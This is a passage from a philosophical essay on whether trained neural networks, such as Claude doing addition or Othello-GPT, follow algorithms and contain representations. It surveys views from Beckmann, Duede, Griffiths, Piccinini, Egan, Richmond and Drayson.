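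Each step in Claude's last-digit path is specific to particular digits. The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" is reliable because 6 + 9 = 15, but we can't infer from it how Claude handles 3 and 4. Adding angles, by contrast, uses the same operation for every pair of numbers, so how the network handles 9 + 5 is evidence of how it should handle 3 + 4. Even so, the network that added modulo 113 had to learn a position for each number separately. If it had never seen 57 in training, nothing would have led it to put 57 in the right place.

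The school method also mixes the two kinds of step. Children memorize a table of facts such as 6 + 9 = 15, then apply it to one column after another. Recalling each fact is a content-specific step. If such steps disqualified a procedure from being an algorithm, the school method would not be one. It works for numbers of any length because it uses the same small table in every column.

By this standard, Claude's two paths amount to a short algorithm. It has intermediate results that we can name, "about 92" and "ends in 5", and a rule for combining them. An algorithm can have steps whose order does not matter, so it can still be an algorithm when the paths run side by side. An accountant, for example, can add up two pages of a ledger in either order before combining the totals.

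It is harder to say whether a network that uses hundreds of heuristics follows an algorithm. To explain how it adds numbers, we have to list the heuristics, and the longer and less regular the list is, the more it resembles a case-by-case description of the network's behaviour. We can always describe the network as summing each heuristic's contribution to the score of each answer and choosing the answer with the highest total, but this describes the output of nearly any network, so it does not explain how this one adds numbers. Shea notes that even a content-specific network need not be a simple look-up table, because later layers can use the result of an early step many times.

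Nikankin and colleagues have good evidence against a single general procedure like the one taught in school, but not against every algorithm. If the heuristics come from a few shared waves, we can predict the whole list of them from a short description, and calling the method an algorithm is informative. Otherwise, there may be no explanation much shorter than the list.

### Are layers steps?

Networks that add give us reason to doubt that we can read an algorithm from a network one layer at a time. Shea treats the transition from one layer to the next as a computational step, which suggests that we could. But Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with different numbers of layers, so one step of the method can take up one layer or several. McCracken and colleagues found that in deeper transformers some nodes in the middle layers already follow the final formula for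 a + b while others in the same layers still respond to a and b separately, so a single layer can contain both an early and a late stage of the calculation.

In Claude, the estimate and the last digit also pass through many of the same layers, so different steps aren't confined to different layers. A result from an early layer can stay in the residual stream until a much later layer uses it.

A network's layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence. In 9999 + 1, the school method carries a 1 through every column, and each carry depends on the one before. If the numbers are long enough, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot work through the columns one at a time in a single pass. It has to work on several columns at once or use some other shortcut, so its design favours parallel methods.

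A language model can get around this limit by writing out its working, because it makes a new pass for each token and each pass takes the text so far as input. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it gives the answer, the carry is a symbol in the text. Replacing that 1 with a 0 would test whether the model uses it. If the answer changed from 95 to 85, the model and its text together would be following the school method, even though each pass might still rely on heuristics or waves.

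## What philosophers conclude about the standard theory

In its classical form, the standard theory describes the mind much as an engineer would describe a cash register. The register stores each intermediate result in its own place, so the engineer can change a carried 1 and leave everything else alone. A carried 1 means the same thing in every sum. The register finishes each step before it starts the next, and there is a fact about which program it runs, even if nobody has looked.

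All four assumptions are hard to apply to trained networks. In the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained to judge statements, every weight helped to store many statements, so no statement was stored separately. GPT-2's induction heads continue repeated sequences in one task and mark the position of a name in another. When Claude adds, it estimates the sum and works out the last digit in many of the same layers. Two different algorithms fitted small XOR networks perfectly.

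Critics of the theory make three complaints that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone claims that a network adds by carrying. The claim could be false because nothing in the network functions as the carried 1. It could be too vague to test because nobody has specified how freely a researcher may re-describe the activations when looking for a carry. Or it could be true but explain nothing, because knowing about the carry doesn't help anyone predict the network's mistakes. Experiments can show that a network doesn't carry, but they can't settle what counts as carrying, and a better definition wouldn't make the carry more useful for predicting mistakes.

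### Habits in place of symbols

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, argue that the standard theory is false of neural networks. Someone who builds a Turing machine decides what each mark stands for, but nobody decides this for hidden nodes. They think researchers find representations in hidden nodes mainly because those researchers already picture the mind as a computer. They also call networks non-decomposable, meaning that nobody can break a network's activity down into operations on symbols.

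Their alternative comes from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that describes experience as it appears to the person having it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote about a blind man who has grown used to his cane. The man feels an object at the tip of the cane, without working out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand and then inferring the object's shape. His past experience has settled into a habit, so he doesn't consult separate memories of it. Beckmann and colleagues compare this to training, in which each example shifts the weights a little and none is stored separately.

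One objection is that engineers often take the activations from a late layer of one network and use them successfully for another task, which suggests that the activations represent something. Beckmann and colleagues reply that each such set of activations belongs to one particular image, not to a general property, and is a representation only for the engineer who chose to use it.

This reply doesn't cover Othello-GPT, because the direction for "C4 is yours" is the same in every game and the network's own later layers respond when researchers edit it. The equality network also seems to decompose into two comparisons. Beckmann and colleagues could answer that these are small networks with well-defined tasks, and that most of the activity in a large language model remains unexplained. That is a good reason to doubt how far the theory extends, but not to reject it for every network.

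The comparison with habit has another weakness. A person who can't say how they recognise a face may still do it in steps, and cognitive scientists introduced unconscious representations to explain such abilities. Beckmann and colleagues set aside questions about the brain, so their account describes what skilled perception is like for the perceiver and doesn't rule out steps the perceiver never notices.

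### Networks as idealised models

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a narrower conclusion. He accepts that hidden activity represents in the sense common in neuroscience, where a representation is an internal state that helps produce behaviour. He asks whether the parts of a network stand for parts of what the network models, as the parts of a good scientific model often do.

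The inputs and outputs of a deep network stand for things in the world, but Duede finds no good general reason to think that the units, layers and weights in between do. In a simple statistical model of house prices, by contrast, the number that multiplies floor area stands for the effect of floor area on price. Duede considers deep networks closer to a lattice gas, a simplified model of a fluid in which everything happens on a grid in separate time steps. A lattice gas can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but its grid doesn't show what real water is made of.

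Duede rejects the argument that networks build complex concepts out of simple ones, layer by layer. In 2018 researchers studied a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms. They reported that its early layers grouped the chemical elements and that later layers captured interactions between them. Duede replies that each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, which shows at most that it represents the previous layer. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, but showing that the photograph also represents the orchard requires a further argument.

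He also rejects an argument from distributed activity. If every unit helps to represent every content, a change to one weight alters what all the units contribute, so there is no reason to expect any single unit to have its own meaning.

This argument is persuasive about units but not about larger vehicles. Three versions of NETtalk had completely different weights but nearly the same clusters of hidden activity, and a direction can have a steady meaning even if every node contributes to it. Duede can reply that he denies only a general presumption, so anyone who claims more for a particular network has to show it. The editing experiments show it for Othello-GPT, but researchers could check that network's board because they already knew the rules of Othello. Duede's warning still applies to a chemist who hopes to discover an unknown mechanism inside a network, because the chemist has no such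 check.

### Symbols in the problem, networks in the mechanism

The case for symbols in the mind has always been indirect. People think systematically, as Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed. They also produce sentences that nobody has said before and learn from few examples. For a long time, only symbol systems seemed able to do all this. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks do it too, so these abilities are no longer good evidence that minds operate on symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

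Learning from few examples depends on a learner's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others. A learner told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because both follow the number line. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", because it reuses characters from the example. Networks trained from scratch often lack the biases people have. Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, can supply some of them.

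Griffiths and colleagues admit that a gap remains between language models and people. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas people need an estimated 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on only that many are less impressive. Small changes in spelling or tone can also make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

Much of the data that networks learn from, such as human language and computer programs, comes from symbol systems. Griffiths and colleagues therefore put symbols at Marr's top level, where they describe the problem that people and networks have to solve. They put networks at the middle level, which describes how the problem is solved. They give up Newell, Simon and Fodor's claim that the mechanism itself operates on symbols, but they can keep the broader standard theory, because internal states can stand for things without being symbols.

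A defender of the classical version can answer, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, that a network that behaves like a symbol system may implement one. Fluent output can't rule this out. Griffiths and colleagues accept that this is possible but expect the truth to lie between networks that implement symbols and networks that don't use them.

Mistakes may be better evidence than successes. Many people accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. According to Griffiths and colleagues, world knowledge also interferes with language models' logical judgements. On some tasks, networks trained by meta-learning also match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do.

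A defender of symbols can blame people's mistakes on limited memory or attention and keep the rules. Griffiths and colleagues suggest a similar defence for networks that fail on long inputs. If both sides may explain failures this way, we can't decide between them from behaviour alone. Griffiths and colleagues recommend looking inside networks, but add that this also requires a philosophical account of when one system implements another.

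### An architecture above the hardware

Piccinini (2025) complains in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that the rules of the debate over symbols in the mind were "always too fuzzy to determine a winner". To fix this, he adds a fourth level to Marr's three levels of analysis. In a computer that multiplies, Marr's top level is multiplication, the middle level is the algorithm, which might add up partial products, and the bottom level is the microchips. Piccinini adds the computational architecture between the algorithm and the microchips. This is the organised set of parts that can run the algorithm, such as a processor and a memory.

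The classical theory requires representations with parts that serve as subjects and predicates, which combine into simple sentences and then into complex ones. It also requires that these representations be digital and run on an architecture like an ordinary computer's. Piccinini argues that brains have no such architecture. He keeps a nonclassical version of the theory, in which some neural representations are structured like sentences but are not digital, and the processes that use them respond to more than their structure.

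Defenders of the classical theory reply that facts about neurons concern only how the brain implements its program. Piccinini answers that an algorithm can't run without an architecture that supports it, so evidence about the brain's hardware is also evidence about which algorithm it runs. He writes about brains, but transformers illustrate the point. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry column by column through a very long sum in a single pass.

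A network with continuous activations could still have digital symbols at a higher level. Ordinary computers run on continuous voltages, and they count as digital because each component treats all the voltages within a band alike. A researcher could test a network for this by slightly changing an activation within the range that supposedly means "carry 1". If the later layers respond to every small difference, the activation is not a digital symbol, though it may still represent the carry.

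### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the most confident view of what researchers could find. They hold that a network that does well on new inputs contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. Such a network must exploit regularities in its data, and learning to do so leaves structure inside it. Structure makes a system compressible. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting conditions doesn't need a record of its position at every moment. Similarly, a short formula largely replaces a full table of sums for the network that learned modular addition.

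They call the ideal account of this structure the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is more faithful the more closely it matches the ur-explanation, layer by layer. This view sensibly implies that language models with random weights contain no learned algorithm for an alignment map to find, however high the map scores, because those models don't generalise.

The definition is less decisive for trained networks. A network's own arithmetic matches its activations perfectly, so faithfulness alone favours the description we already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be short enough to give understanding, but a shorter explanation usually leaves something out. Researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and different choices may lead to different algorithms. Matching an explanation to a network layer by layer is also awkward when a single layer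 contains both early and late stages of a calculation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is nevertheless unique. A realist can treat rival descriptions as parts of it. In the hand-built XOR network, for example, one longer algorithm included both short ones. This works whenever someone can produce the longer algorithm, but the search for XOR algorithms in trained networks gave no general reason to expect that one exists.

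Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. Even if the field does need the principle, that isn't evidence that the principle is true. A network could follow a definite algorithm that is too long or too strange for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

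### Content as a gloss

People who agree on a network's algorithm could still disagree about whether it helps to say what the network's states represent. Fodor holds that a mental state has its content essentially, so a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, denies this for the contents that interest most people, such as edges and faces. She distinguishes these from mathematical contents, the inputs and outputs of the function a device computes.

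Her main example is a filter in Marr's theory of vision that takes in brightness values and calculates how sharply they change across an image. It would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or if it were in a world where light behaved differently. Theorists say it represents changes in light because they want to explain how people see, and because sharp changes in brightness usually mark the boundaries of objects in our environment.

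Egan imagines a planet where a mechanism identical to our edge detector tracks shadows instead. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows, but readers would find that description harder to use, and the computational theory would be the same. She concludes that contents like "edge" belong to an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematical theory to the ability it is supposed to explain.

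For example, the states of a network that adds modulo 12 stand for the numbers 0 to 11 whatever anyone uses it for. In a clock those numbers stand for hours, and in a program that transposes music they stand for the twelve notes of an octave. If the network gives 3 for 9 + 5, it has made a mathematical error. If it gives 2, the sum is right, but the time may be wrong, because on the night the clocks go forward, five hours after 9 p.m. is 3 a.m. On Egan's view, the network then misrepresents the hour only relative to the task of telling the time.

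The editing experiments on Othello-GPT seem to count against Egan, because they suggest that content does more than make a theory easier to read. She can answer that the computational theory already includes the states, the operations on them and general facts about the surroundings, such as the rules of Othello. Those are enough to derive the effect of an edit, and the label "C4 is yours" helps people follow the derivation. The experiments can't decide between these views, because both predict the same results.

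It is harder to say what gives a device its mathematical content. The same electronic gate computes AND or OR depending on which voltage we call 1. Egan says that no causal or evolutionary relation is likely to connect a device's states to numbers, and that computational science succeeds without one. That seems right about scientific practice, but it leaves open which function a device computes. Richmond reports in *How Computation Explains* that Egan considers a mapping from physical states to numbers only a necessary condition for a successful computational explanation, so something else must rule out Putnam's rock.

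### What computational talk is for

Richmond doesn't think that philosophers need a definition of computation to exclude the rock. In Richmond's view, cognitive scientists borrow from computer science in the same way that scientists use equations for fluids to model traffic jams, although traffic is not a fluid. Hospital teams have likewise borrowed the methods of Formula 1 pit crews to hand patients over after surgery. Computer science gives cognitive scientists a language for describing how a brain moves from input to output, and knowledge of how much time and other resources different procedures need. The borrowing succeeds if the models describe the brain's causal structure well.

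Someone could still offer a model on which a rock adds 5 and 7, so a form of the old worry remains. Richmond replies that an astronomer can't support a theory of the solar system merely by finding some mapping between its equations and the planets, and that a neuroscientist who defended a model of memory that way would be "laughed out of the lab meeting". Scientists already know a good deal about which parts of the brain matter for memory, and this knowledge rules out most mappings.

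Trained networks make that reply harder to defend. Researchers know every causal detail of a network but still disagree about how flexible an alignment map may be. Most would reject a map that computes the answers itself. But researchers found a spurious carry in Llama using a linear map, and it took further experiments to cast doubt on the result. Richmond can say that science normally tests models this way, in which case no definition of computation would have made those experiments unnecessary.

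Richmond treats representation the same way in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*. Someone who finds an unknown computer on a beach might suppose that its electrical pulses stand for 1s and 0s. They can then use logic and arithmetic as a ready-made model of how the pulses affect one another. Neuroscientists say that a brain area represents faces because the relation between an object's visible features and whether it is a face is a good model of what that area does. By the same reasoning, the rules of Othello are a good model of Othello-GPT.

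On this account, when we call something a misrepresentation, we mean that it departs from the relation we are using as the model. A researcher who wants to explain why Othello-GPT nearly always plays legally can set aside a false reading of C4, but one who studies the network's local rules will want to explain it, just as psychologists study why people see faces in electrical outlets.

Richmond can agree that an illegal move breaks the rules whoever is watching. His account concerns the further claim that a state inside the network was mistaken. That claim relies on a model the researcher chooses, but the model must be accurate and fit with what else researchers know, so error doesn't depend only on what the researcher finds interesting. Richmond also doesn't deny that representation is a real property, but he argues that we can understand how representational explanations work without settling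 what that property is.

### Representations as theoretical posits

Drayson (2025) argues in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* that we have reason to believe in representations if our best-supported theories need them to explain things. Thomson and Piccinini (2018) had claimed that this view is out of date, because neuroscientists now observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory. In one of their examples, researchers electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often.

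The philosopher Ian Hacking had defended a similar idea about electrons, which physicists use to change the charge on a metal ball. "If you can spray them, they are real," he wrote. Drayson replies that the monkey experiment intervenes on the firing of neurons. To call it an intervention on a representation, we need a theory of how the firing stands for a direction of motion.

A critic could say that physicists also need some theory to know they are spraying electrons. Some defenders of Hacking's idea answer that instruments can detect an electron's causal properties. Drayson points out that this answer doesn't work for representations, because a state is a representation by virtue of its content, and instruments don't detect content.

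She limits her argument to organisms, but it applies at least as well to networks. Researchers can read every activation exactly and set it to any value, so they could hardly observe or manipulate a network better. But they can't tell from an activation of 0.7 alone that it means "C4 is yours". Adding a direction to the activations changes some numbers, and to call this an edit to the board, researchers need a theory about what the numbers stand for.

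If Drayson is right, a theory of representation that applied to a network without explaining anything would give us no reason to believe that the network has representations. Researchers have reason to believe that Othello-GPT represents the board as long as positing that representation explains the effects of edits better than an account that doesn't mention it.
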